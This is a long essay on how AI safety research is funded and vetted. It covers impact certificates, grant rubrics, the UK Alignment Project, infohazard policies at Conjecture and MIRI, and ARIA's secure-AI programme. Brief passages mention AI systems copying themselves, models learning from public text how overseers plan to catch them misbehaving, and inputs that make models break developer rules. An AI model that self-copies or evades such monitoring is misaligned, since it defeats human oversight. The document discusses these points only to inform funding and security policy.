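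The buyers had promised to judge each finished project as if it were a new application that was certain to succeed. Alexander called this rule "meaningless/underspecified" in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, because a finished project has a record that the judges can't ignore. One option was to "just wing it" and ask experts what the outcome was worth.

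### Gambles that cost the gambler nothing

An investor in certificates can lose only the purchase price, however much harm the project does. If the project ends in disaster, its certificates are worth nothing, the same as if it had achieved nothing. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) explains that investors may therefore pay a high price for certificates in a project that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

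One commenter imagined a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well. If it does, its certificates will be worth $1 million, so they are worth $100,000 today. Suppose the project costs $50,000 and does $1 million of damage the other 90% of the time. On average, the world loses $800,000 and the investors make $50,000. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, can't correct this because $100,000 is the right price for the certificates.

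The problem is milder with ordinary grants. One funder's misjudgment is still enough to get a harmful project funded, but a grant maker who expects the harm has no reason to pay for the project, whereas an investor may still invest despite expecting it.

A team building such a market wanted buyers to pay no more than a project's expected value before it started. In the example, that value is negative, so nobody should buy. But the price depends on the most generous buyer, so careful buyers can't lower it by staying away. Hindsight also makes a successful project look less risky than it was.

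Another proposal was to make participants put down a deposit, which the funder destroys if the project does harm. In the example, any deposit above about $56,000 would make the gamble unprofitable, because the investors would lose it nine times in ten. Deposits work much less well against rare disasters. If the chance of harm were 1% and the expected profit still $50,000, the deposit would have to exceed $5 million, which few independent researchers or small investors could raise. A leaked idea that speeds up dangerous AI is probably closer to this case.

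Insurance could cover more. The seller would insure against the full cost of any harm, as later assessed by a trusted board, and the insurer would base the premium on the risk. But researchers would have to buy the insurance at the start, before most of them have thought of selling certificates, and the board would have to recognise the harm when it happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Alexander found it hard to measure the effects of a published survey even with the finished paper. Tracing an AI company's efficiency gain to one researcher's forum post would be much harder.

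The team behind the market replied that prizes already reward good outcomes without penalizing bad ones, and that nobody can stop a rich person from paying for past work. It also saw a large benefit for funders, who would have only a tenth as many projects to evaluate if one in ten succeeded. But it took the risk seriously enough to set up a working group and cancel its next contest. The markets run since then have been too small, and too far from dangerous research, to show who was right.

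### Where the schemes stand

By spring 2024, Manifund was "less excited by impact certs than before" and had not found a case where they led to better funding decisions. In 2026 it still described bringing them to AI safety as a dream. Alexander has continued to make grants, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports funding for 42 of 654 applicants. Some others were turned down because the evaluators couldn't investigate their proposals deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them.

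Regranting has lasted better. Manifund sought between $2 million and $5 million for its 2026 programme. The larger plan would initially give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more people. Many of Manifund's best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, and it invited such employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets. They can judge technical work better than most grant makers, but if Ines reported her finding to one of them, she would be telling someone whose employer could use it.

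## Written criteria, expert panels and conditions on the money

Grant makers who phone a referee and regrantors who back a former student both rely on personal judgement. A funder can instead write down its criteria in advance, have several people score every application against them, and pay in stages as the work gets done. Government research agencies mostly work like this, and some people think private funders of AI safety should too.

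### The case for scoring applications

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued at length for written criteria. The group had run out of money after applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, which all turned it down with little explanation. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter, and Open Philanthropy doubted the group's political skill but did not say how it had judged this.

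The critic used LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies to check the backgrounds of the people working on AI safety grants at these five funders. Six had some experience at charities outside effective altruism, such as a decade of fundraising. None appeared to have worked as a grant maker at a conventional foundation. The critic left out staff who handle other causes. One of them, at Longview, had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years and could have advised Longview's AI team.

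Inexperience would matter less if grant makers could learn from their results. A malaria funder can check whether malaria rates fell where it spent money. A funder of AI governance papers can count citations, but it can't observe whether a paper made a catastrophe less likely, and evidence from an actual catastrophe would come too late to be useful. Grant makers may therefore become more confident over ten years of practice without getting better at choosing what to fund.

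The critic proposed a published rubric that assigns points to each criterion and explains how to earn them. It was based on a system the critic had helped to run for five years, which funded homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, 3 for getting clients health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the organisers averaged the scores and published the ranking.

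Under the proposal, AI safety funders could overrule the total score if they wrote down why, which answers much of the complaint that points are too rigid. Grant makers who like a weak project would have to give it a false score or defend the exception in writing, and most people who work for charities would dislike doing either.

Applicants would also know what to aim for. The critic hired staff without knowing what donors expected, and might have turned down the work if the targets had been clear, which would have saved about $2 million. Newcomers to the field might gain the most, because reviewers using a rubric can award points for a sound plan whether or not anyone knows the applicant. The critic put the cost at roughly half a percent of what a funder gives away. For a funder that gives $100 million a year, that is about $600,000, enough for a couple of full-time staff.

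### Why funders still rely on judgement

One grant maker told the critic that applicants would game the targets. If a funder rewards meetings with congressional staff, advocates can arrange hundreds of pointless meetings. The critic proposed adding points for the quality of the meetings. That would help, but somebody has to judge the quality, and enough such additions would bring back much of the discretion that the rubric was supposed to remove.

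A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund used formal criteria, though the critic could point to several foundations that publish theirs. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, so no single list of criteria would describe them all. The fund did score applications, but it didn't tell applicants what would earn a given score. A lead investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the fund approved a grant if the average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9.

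Another of the fund's managers had suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grant makers mostly had to make qualitative guesses.

Open Philanthropy published its criteria for governance grants in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Staff weighed these as a whole, without assigning points. The critic could connect the rejection letter to only about half of the criteria.

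Grant makers are also short of time, and writing a good rubric would take some of them away from applications for weeks. But the rubric might save time afterwards by discouraging applicants who have no chance.

Some funders have since published more about what they want. Macroscopic Ventures had sent the critic a few sentences that gave no reasons. In 2026 it joined a governance funding call of around $10 million, and Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* explains what the funders look for in applicants and what they won't fund.

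The critique was about governance grants, and much of the anger in it came from a belief that funders prefer research to lobbying, but its argument about unexamined bias applies equally to technical grants. The scoring system is harder to transfer, because a homelessness funder can count the apartments it wants people to live in, while a count of papers is a poor measure of an alignment funder's goal of understanding and controlling AI systems.

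One advantage of technical work is that other researchers can often rerun an experiment. A rubric could give points for a clear hypothesis, a fair comparison and a statement of what result would count as failure. That would catch a good deal of sloppy work, provided reviewers give similar scores. It would help much less in deciding which hypotheses are worth spending $50,000 to test.

### The Alignment Project

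The main public example of the procedural approach is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets five criteria. A proposal must be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team must be able to deliver it. "Actionable" means the research should have tangible outputs and a plan for getting them to people who can use them.

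Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget, plus their five most relevant pieces of past work. UK AISI researchers, acting as "research sponsors", reviewed the submissions. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor.

The sponsors had no vote on the final applications. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a separate panel assessed the applications, to avoid bias from sponsors who had become advocates, and a selection board made the decisions. This is a sensible answer to a problem with vouching: the person who knows an applicant best often also wants them to succeed.

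UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 8% of all applications and about 60% of the shortlist. The funded projects are spread across eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

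Both announcements in February 2026 promised a second round that summer, but there has not been one. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although UK AISI expected to run other academic grants. The same page puts the first round's awards at over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

New backers had added £12 million to the fund since its launch. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's total. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and government bodies from Canada and Australia. UK AISI has seven outside advisers on the fund's research focus, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research.

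A fund that takes money from AI companies has to persuade people that the companies don't choose the research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its grant does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that reviewers have already vetted. This is plausible because OpenAI joined after the first applications had come in. But the rules allow each funder in the coalition to score applications by its own criteria, so the independence of a future round would depend on which funders did so.

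The procedure is also less mechanical than the critic's rubric. An application must pass all five criteria, but the published rules assign them no points or weights, and UK AISI told applicants it would judge the first stage "holistically". The roughly 700 applicants who missed the shortlist got no individual feedback. The Alignment Project adds known criteria and a second group of judges who have not worked with the applicant.

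The formal call suits people with employers best. UK AISI's *How to apply* invites any "independent team worldwide", but the lead applicant needs an employment contract with a host organisation for the whole project. UK AISI offered to pair independent researchers with a host, case by case. It also warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Other formal calls have a similar bias. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, a notice about a Schmidt Sciences call, says the funder prefers collaborations among several investigators and laboratories.

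### Writing the worry about capabilities into a call

None of the Alignment Project's five criteria covers whether the research might also make AI systems more powerful. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two challenges: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Ines's study of why models abandon a safety instruction would fit either. The demand for actionable results might even encourage her to publish, because applicants have to explain how they will share their findings and consider what industry needs.

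In *AI alignment topics*, an early call for proposals, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered funding for "differential progress, which advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". He judged the proposals himself and admitted to a bias towards topics that seemed important to him.

The test is hard to apply. Christiano suggested studying, among other topics, how few human ratings a developer needs to train a system to behave well. Progress on that would help alignment by making careful human supervision affordable, but it would also make training cheaper for everyone. The two effects have no common unit, so it is hard to tell which is larger.

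Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Applicants first sent 300 words, and staff decided which to investigate. For a small grant, a fuller proposal and a short video call were usually enough. Staff and their technical advisers tried to choose areas that would help with safety, rather than include a separate test for differential progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew.

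Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to those research areas, sets a narrower rule. For work on inputs that make a model break its developer's rules, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where the model competently pursues a harmful goal. It ruled out simple mistakes and confusion because it expected these to go away as developers made models "more generally capable". This keeps charitable money away from problems that AI companies will solve anyway, but it wouldn't stop a grantee from finding something those companies would want.

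One call suggests a way to measure the difference, at least in cybersecurity. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which develops AI models, asks whether researchers can train a model to "differentially improve defensive skills", such as finding and repairing flaws, while barely improving its ability to attack. The company proposes training a model for defence and then testing how much it has improved at both defence and attack. If it repairs 20% more flaws and exploits 5% more, for example, the training has favoured defence. The company warns that such a gap might disappear once attackers work on the model. This is one of several suggested topics, and applicants working on the others don't have to show a comparable result.

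A funder that wanted to score discretion directly would have to decide how much it counts. Suppose a rubric gives up to 80 points for the research and 20 for the applicant's plan for handling risky results, and two people apply:

| Applicant | Research (80) | Handling risky results (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant and careless | 74 | 3 | 77 |
| Competent and careful | 56 | 17 | 73 |

The careless applicant wins unless discretion counts for more than about 24% of the total, and few funders would give that much weight to a quality that most projects never need. A minimum score works better. If everyone needs at least 10 of the 20 points for handling risky results, the careless applicant fails however good the research is. The Alignment Project already applies this kind of rule by requiring applicants to pass every criterion, so it could add a sixth criterion without any argument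 over weights.

Reviewers apply even a well-designed criterion to a proposal, so they can miss risks that emerge during the research. Ines discovered her efficiency gain in the fifth month. Her application would not have mentioned it, and an honest reviewer would have given her project full marks for safety.

### Paying in stages and paying in kind

Conditions on the money still apply after the decision. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. A grantee who can't finish must tell the fund, which may then stop paying or ask for part of the money back, as far as the grant agreement and the law allow. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the same payment system for an earlier scheme with awards of up to £200,000.

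Monthly payments limit a funder's loss to a month or two of money, instead of a year's, if a grantee does nothing. Waiting to be paid is harder for people without savings. A university can pay a salary until it is reimbursed, but an independent researcher has rent due before the first report. Paying by milestone also suits some research badly, because a grantee who finds in month three that the original question was a mistake may keep working on it to get paid.

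Large private grants can have stages too. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will receive a base of $108 million and another $52 million depending on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. Stages like these matter more now that funders decide faster and give more at once. Of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving had made by September 2026, more than half were from that year.

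Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* provide up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for customising AI models. Applicants had to send a one-page summary and the CVs of all expected contributors by 25 September, and the company planned to review the proposals within a week. A quick review is less risky than it would be for cash, because grantees can't spend credits on personal expenses. But credits can't pay salaries either, and they don't prevent capabilities research, which uses the same training runs as safety research.

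A funder can also ask grantees to work on site. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, along with office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The institute strongly prefers applicants who will work at a hub, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. Staff review proposals first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. The published criteria include concrete milestones within one to three years.

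Foresight says the hubs are for collaboration. They might also provide some of the close contact that Charlie Steiner called strong vetting, because people who share an office notice who is working and who talks too freely. But sharing an office also gives a careless researcher more people to talk to, and the hubs exclude anyone who can't spend time in either city.

### Checks on collaborators

Governments often worry about research security, meaning the theft of research or interference with it, especially by other states. UK AISI's published checks for the Alignment Project deal mostly with more ordinary risks. UK AISI screens applicants with Spotlight, a government tool, verifies that the organisation legally exists, assesses its finances and runs anti-money-laundering checks. It may also investigate further. Applicants can be of any nationality.

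Applicants must name their key collaborators, with roles and affiliations. But the fund's agreement is with the host organisation, which receives all the money and passes on each collaborator's share. UK AISI told hosts that they should bear the risks and responsibilities that come with the collaborators they choose. When UK AISI pairs an independent researcher with a host, much of the problem of deciding whether to trust that researcher therefore falls to a university or charity that may never have met them.

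The publication arrangements are closer to what Ines's case needs. UK AISI decides any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the source of the money, and advises grantees to clarify the requirements before they release results. Grantees typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor, so Ines would have someone to consult. She could also have asked for dedicated computing hardware on security grounds.

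The intellectual property terms, by contrast, let grantees own what they invent but give the Alignment Project a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. Under that wording, the fund could license a discovery like Ines's to an AI company, including one of its backers.

### Holding grants until computing use is proved

A 2026 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would hold grants in escrow, an account that neither side can draw on freely, until the laboratory supplied a cryptographic proof of how it had used its computers. Funders would rely on this proof instead of trusting the laboratory's reports, and it would not reveal the details of the laboratory's work. The proposal was written in the expectation of a flood of money from newly rich AI company staff, and out of fear that recipients would pass off other work as safety research.

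Each chip would have an identity number, and sensors would compare the reported computing with the electricity used, so a laboratory couldn't hide a second cluster. Software in a sealed part of the hardware would monitor the AI system for forbidden actions, such as copying itself. If either check failed, payments would stop within milliseconds.

A commenter objected that donors mostly fund academic groups, nonprofits and small teams, while the leading AI companies pay for their own safety work out of revenue. Withholding a grant would therefore give donors no leverage over the companies whose computing matters most. The commenter did think proof of computing use was a very promising tool for governments that want to regulate those companies.

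The reply is convincing, and independent researchers pose a further difficulty. Ines might pass every check, because she used her computers for exactly the experiments she had promised. But she could publish the finding that worries her funder in a forum post, using almost no computing power.

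## Keeping dangerous ideas among trusted researchers

If Ines doesn't post her finding that evening, she still has to decide whom to tell. Other alignment researchers could use the safety fix, and she would have to ask someone who knows more than she does to find out whether the efficiency gain is new.

A grant-funded researcher described almost the same predicament as a hypothetical on the forum LessWrong in 2022. Someone working alone on how models behave in unfamiliar situations stumbles on a trick that makes models learn general rules much faster. The trick improves scores on tests of whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless. It also lets a small model, trained on the person's own workstation, predict text better than one of OpenAI's big models of the time. Telling the wrong person could bring dangerous AI much closer. The discoverer has no trusted colleagues and can think only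 of sending a panicked email to someone famous.

The post also describes a less dramatic and probably more common case, in which someone plans an alignment project that draws on obscure but published capabilities research. Asking publicly whether anyone has tried the idea would be the obvious way to avoid duplicating work, but it would also point capabilities researchers to it.

### The case for silence

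In 2024 a different LessWrong author argued that almost any idea about AI could be an exfohazard, and that researchers should therefore share such ideas only privately with trusted alignment researchers, or not at all.

The author sees alignment as a race to learn how to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, before anyone builds an unsafe one. So the author wants researchers to judge a publication by differential progress, or how much it speeds up alignment relative to capabilities. Suppose alignment needs ten more years and capabilities need eight. An idea that saves alignment six months and capabilities seven would advance both fields but leave alignment 25 months behind instead of 24.

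The author expects most publications to have this effect, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, with far more money and computing power. A safe system is also a much narrower target than a powerful one, so few insights help only with safety. Work that makes AI more understandable or helpful is useful to anyone building it. The author also suspects alignment researchers tend to be more rational, and so need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do. This is the weakest reason, because people easily believe such things about their own side.

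Part of the post rebuts excuses for publishing dangerous ideas. It argues that repeating a partly known idea still brings it to more people's attention, that a warning label shows readers which ideas are powerful, and that even a small contribution in the wrong direction should be avoided. A commenter on the 2022 post had also worried that future AI systems will train on the public internet and could learn there how researchers plan to catch them misbehaving.

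Other researchers replied that alignment work rarely produces ideas that help capabilities much. Even if they are right about most ideas, an author who waits a month can still publish, but can't take an idea back once it is published or foresee who will use it. This is a good argument for delay but a weaker one for permanent silence, because alignment researchers lose out for as long as a useful result is withheld.

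The author admitted that researchers had nowhere to share such work privately. He or she advised them to keep it to themselves or, if that was too difficult, to stop thinking about AI and take up something like a computer game. An independent researcher who followed this advice for a year would have nothing to show the next funder.

### A private place to ask

The 2022 post proposed a central hub, separate from any one organisation, where anyone could submit research they didn't want to publish. A small group of readers, bound by confidentiality contracts, would look through the submissions, offer guidance and notice when two people were working on the same thing. The hub was meant to hold alignment work that overlapped with capabilities a little too much to publish, not the most dangerous secrets in the field, so ordinary good security would be enough.

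The author then consulted about a dozen people in the field. They said the hub might be useful if it became widely used, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had, and nobody was keen to coordinate it. The author also expected people at large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. Running the hub would probably mean paying highly trusted researchers to manage other people's secrets instead of doing research. The author concluded that the proposal didn't fill the gap well.

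The author may have asked the wrong people. Anyone well known enough to be contacted probably already has trusted colleagues, and the hub was meant for people who don't.

Another researcher preferred a single shared workspace, with documents and chat like those inside a laboratory, and was sure people would use it. The workspace would need less coordination, but every member would see every idea.

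In the same discussion, a newcomer who was also living on a grant asked what to do in the meantime. The author suggested avoiding questionable topics, getting to know people in the field, and talking to someone at the organisation that had awarded the grant. The last suggestion seems underrated, because a funder already has a relationship with the grantee and a reason to care about leaks. Every grant agreement could name a trusted adviser whom the grantee can call about a worrying result.

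Advising needn't take much time. If one in 50 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants had led to such a call, the adviser would have taken about 16 in nine years. The adviser would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous result and no employer who could profit from it. Several small funders could share an adviser.

### Conjecture's rules

Some organisations have written rules for their own staff. Conjecture, an AI safety company, set out in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) how it planned to stop the spread of ideas that might speed up AI development. The rules cover obvious hazards, such as code that trains networks faster, as well as Conjecture's interest in a published technique, because revealing that interest could be enough to draw attention to the technique.

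| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Listed groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and one other organisation | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumes this is permanent |

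The coordinator knows every secret and private project, helps to set the level of each, and settles disputes over whom to tell. At Conjecture the coordinator was Connor Leahy, who ran the company. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Conjecture assigned levels to whole projects because nobody can keep track of the levels of a hundred separate ideas. It also asked staff, where possible, to discuss secrets aloud instead of in writing.

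Requiring everyone to agree protects against the unilateralist's curse, but it also gives the most anxious member a veto. If ten people each independently have a one-in-ten chance of objecting to a harmless release, somebody will object 65% of the time. This matters because, by Conjecture's rough guess, 99% of ideas aren't solutions and are valuable only because sharing them helps other people think.

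For the outside check, Conjecture was considering Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A panel like this could also advise independent researchers, who have no coordinator of their own.

Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders, but would be lenient about honest mistakes. It relied mostly on reputation to enforce agreements with other organisations, because anyone who broke one would find it hard to regain trust in such a small field. Reputation is a weaker deterrent for independent researchers, because a newcomer has little of it to lose and leaked ideas are hard to trace.

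### How many people can keep a secret

Conjecture justified its short lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that they all keep it is 0.99 to the 30th power, or 74%. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%.

The same formula gives the largest group that can keep a secret with at least 90% probability. If each of *n* people keeps it with probability *p*, *pⁿ* must be at least 0.9, so *n* can be at most ln 0.9 ÷ ln *p*. The limit is ten people if each is 99% reliable, two at 95% and one at 90%. In a group of 30, each member would need to be about 99.65% reliable.

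Grant making can easily exceed these limits. If 40 evaluators read an application that contains a dangerous idea, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that none of them leaks it is 67%. A funder could ask applicants to leave the dangerous part out of the form and explain it to one person.

The limit also depends on how long the secret must be kept. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping it for a year, the limit is about ten person-years, such as ten people for one year or one person for ten years.

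The calculation assumes that people leak independently, and they probably don't. Suppose four secrets in five are too dull for anyone to repeat, and each person has a 5% chance of leaking the fifth. Each person still keeps 99% of secrets, but the chance that all 30 keep a given secret is 84%, not the 74% that independence implies. A larger group can also make each person more likely to leak, because something 30 people know may not feel very secret to any of them. A single break-in to a shared server could expose everything, and Conjecture wrote these rules to prevent accidental leaks, not spying.

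The average also hides differences between people. If 29 people never leak and one keeps secrets only 70% of the time, the average is still 99%, but the group as a whole keeps a secret only 70% of the time. Leaving that one person out would prevent the leaks, and a good referee might know who it is.

### Ideas learned in confidence

People who hear a dangerous idea may not agree that it is dangerous. One LessWrong author proposed that they still not pass it on if the person who told them considers it hazardous. The rule doesn't apply to ideas they already knew or later work out for themselves.

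Alignment researchers disagree widely about where the risk lies, and nobody can be sure who is right. If listeners may repeat whatever they consider harmless, the least worried person who hears an idea decides whether it spreads, and sensible researchers will stop confiding in each other. The exception prevents abuse. Without it, in the author's example, a stranger could declare birds an exfohazard and you could never mention birds again.

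The author also considered a version with a time limit, in which a listener who would have found the idea within a week has to keep it secret for only a week. This limit would be hard to apply, since few people can say when they would have thought of something. Listeners might also use a secret in their own research without telling anyone, or drift towards the same topic and sincerely believe they discovered the idea independently.

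Grant makers would find even the basic rule awkward, because they hear ideas from many people. If two applicants separately confide the same idea, the grant maker can't introduce them without revealing something. But the grant maker could ask both for permission, and most researchers would probably be relieved to have someone to talk to.

### Work that donors cannot see

Secrecy makes it harder for a funder to tell whether research is good. The best-known example is MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them.

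Nate Soares, who led MIRI, thought it was very hard to predict where basic insights would lead. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the rounding errors in a calculation, makes computing more reliable but not faster, so publishing a result like that would be safe. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the invention of machine learning. Soares didn't know whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and finding out might take years.

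He also thought that secrecy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves flinching away from new ideas because they hadn't checked whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether to publish it. This is an advantage if the reports are accurate, but they came from people who already favoured the policy.

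Soares expected the secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and would get less feedback from outsiders. It would also have more trouble raising money, because donors couldn't easily tell whether the hidden work deserved support. He thought MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because it was less short of money than before.

MIRI began a fundraiser four days later and reported raising $946,981 from 345 donors, which passed its first target of $500,000 but missed its second of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). Many people were still willing to give, though they could judge MIRI by years of earlier publications. The total doesn't show how many others stopped giving.

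One long-standing donor, who reviewed AI safety organisations every year by comparing their output with their budgets, did stop giving to MIRI. MIRI had published almost nothing in 2018 and planned to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. The donor didn't want to push researchers to reveal hazards to get funding. But paying anyone who claims to have an important secret would attract charlatans, and a team might also be silent because it has failed or because it enjoys having secrets. If good and bad teams are equally quiet, a donor can't use their silence to tell them apart. The donor could not "in good faith" donate that year, and also noted that MIRI already had a large budget and large reserves.

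The reviewer suggested that major donors could read the secret work and tell smaller donors whether it was worth supporting. If MIRI had such an arrangement, it hadn't told the reviewer. The idea is sound as long as the major donors are competent to judge the work and willing to say if it isn't worth supporting, and it shares the secret with only a few more people.

When the reviewer raised the problem again a year later, one commenter replied that little had changed, because hardly anyone outside MIRI had checked its work even when it was public. But according to commenters in the same discussion, Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's earlier research, then gave MIRI a substantial grant because it liked a paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Under the 2018 policy, MIRI would have kept such a result private by default.

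A researcher whose work MIRI funded thought donors could judge an organisation by the work it published, and accept that some of their money would pay for work they never saw. That is reasonable for an organisation with several projects, but an independent researcher whose only project is secret has no public work for donors to judge.

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called the first year of the policy "a great year" and said that research was continuing at a good pace and that three research staff had joined. MIRI's next annual report described slower progress than expected. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that it would stop focusing on them. By 2024 it had turned mainly to policy work and public communication. MIRI deserves credit for admitting the failure, but for two years its donors had little to rely on except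 its own reports, and outsiders still couldn't examine what had gone wrong.

### Paying for secrecy

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, tried to build secrecy into a grant from the start. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and set aside £18 million for one organisation to do the machine-learning work. ARIA wrote in an early notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, that it expected much of this research not to be public by default and most inventions to be trade secrets.

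ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the April call for proposals, says that the research could produce capabilities that people might misuse, and that poor security could let those capabilities spread "unintentionally and irreversibly". ARIA therefore wanted a careful process for deciding what to publish, and planned to have researchers from another part of the programme look for weaknesses in it.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the main call in June 2025, required a secure environment to prevent leaks of trained models or concrete algorithmic ideas. The host organisation also needed excellent cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that its decisions about AI served humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet these standards, but they could set up a separate nonprofit. Applicants had up to 40 pages for questions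 about the organisation and only 10 for the research. They also had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources.

ARIA would have avoided much of MIRI's problem with donors, because the team would have reported its progress to ARIA against agreed technical milestones. But an independent researcher could take part only by joining or founding an institution. The programme's theory projects, which feed into open-source tools, were easier for independent researchers to join. Two of the 22 listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page are led by people described as independent researchers.

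ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities he had wanted the team to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen nobody. So the cancellation is not evidence that the security conditions were too strict. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

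Soares made part of this argument in 2018. He wrote that if AI companies were already close to very powerful systems, MIRI's results would be less likely to influence capabilities, and there would be less reason to hide them. Dalrymple now plans to release the programme's remaining toolkit as open source, partly so that AI companies can use it to improve their models' formal reasoning.

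## How far alignment research advances capabilities, and the case for publishing it

When the Long-Term Future Fund was asking the public for money in 2023, one reader replied that they would otherwise have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day, but they had heard the theory that AI safety was "a front for funding advancement of AI capabilities" and thought it "at least kind of true". That was a large sum for the fund, which had raised about $1.1 million by 13 September, or about $3.3 million with matching money from Open Philanthropy (Linch, 2023).

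Linch replied that nobody could promise that a donation would do more good than harm. Linch thought that hardly any attempt to improve the long-term future has more than a 60 or 70% chance of turning out well, and that the most obvious way for the fund to fail was to advance capabilities more than safety. Linch also gave three reasons to worry about this fund in particular. Its managers were more optimistic than most LessWrong readers about aligning AI with methods close to the ones companies already use, and such work probably helps capabilities more than other approaches do. Some grantees went on to work at AI companies. The fund had also tracked its harmful grants so poorly that Linch couldn't have listed the ten worst. Linch still guessed that the fund was more careful than most other large funders of its kind.

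A funder can accept poor odds on each grant if it makes many grants. Suppose 100 grants each have a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the outcomes are independent, the total is positive about 97% of the time. If all 100 succeed or fail together because they rest on the same assumption about how AI will develop, the total is positive only 60% of the time. Linch thought real grants were highly, though not completely, correlated, and that one very bad grant might outweigh all the good ones.

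Oliver Habryka, who evaluated a few of the fund's grants, was also very worried. Habryka thought it unlikely that AI safety was a front, but found it plausible that AI companies had captured much of the field.

### Side effects and deliberate capabilities work

The donor's theory does not distinguish between safety research that advances capabilities by accident and decisions by people who worry about safety to build powerful AI. Another of the fund's managers, who then worked at ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, made this distinction and thought that nearly all the capabilities advances made in the name of AI safety were deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic both openly aimed to build leading models, and GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a side effect of alignment research.

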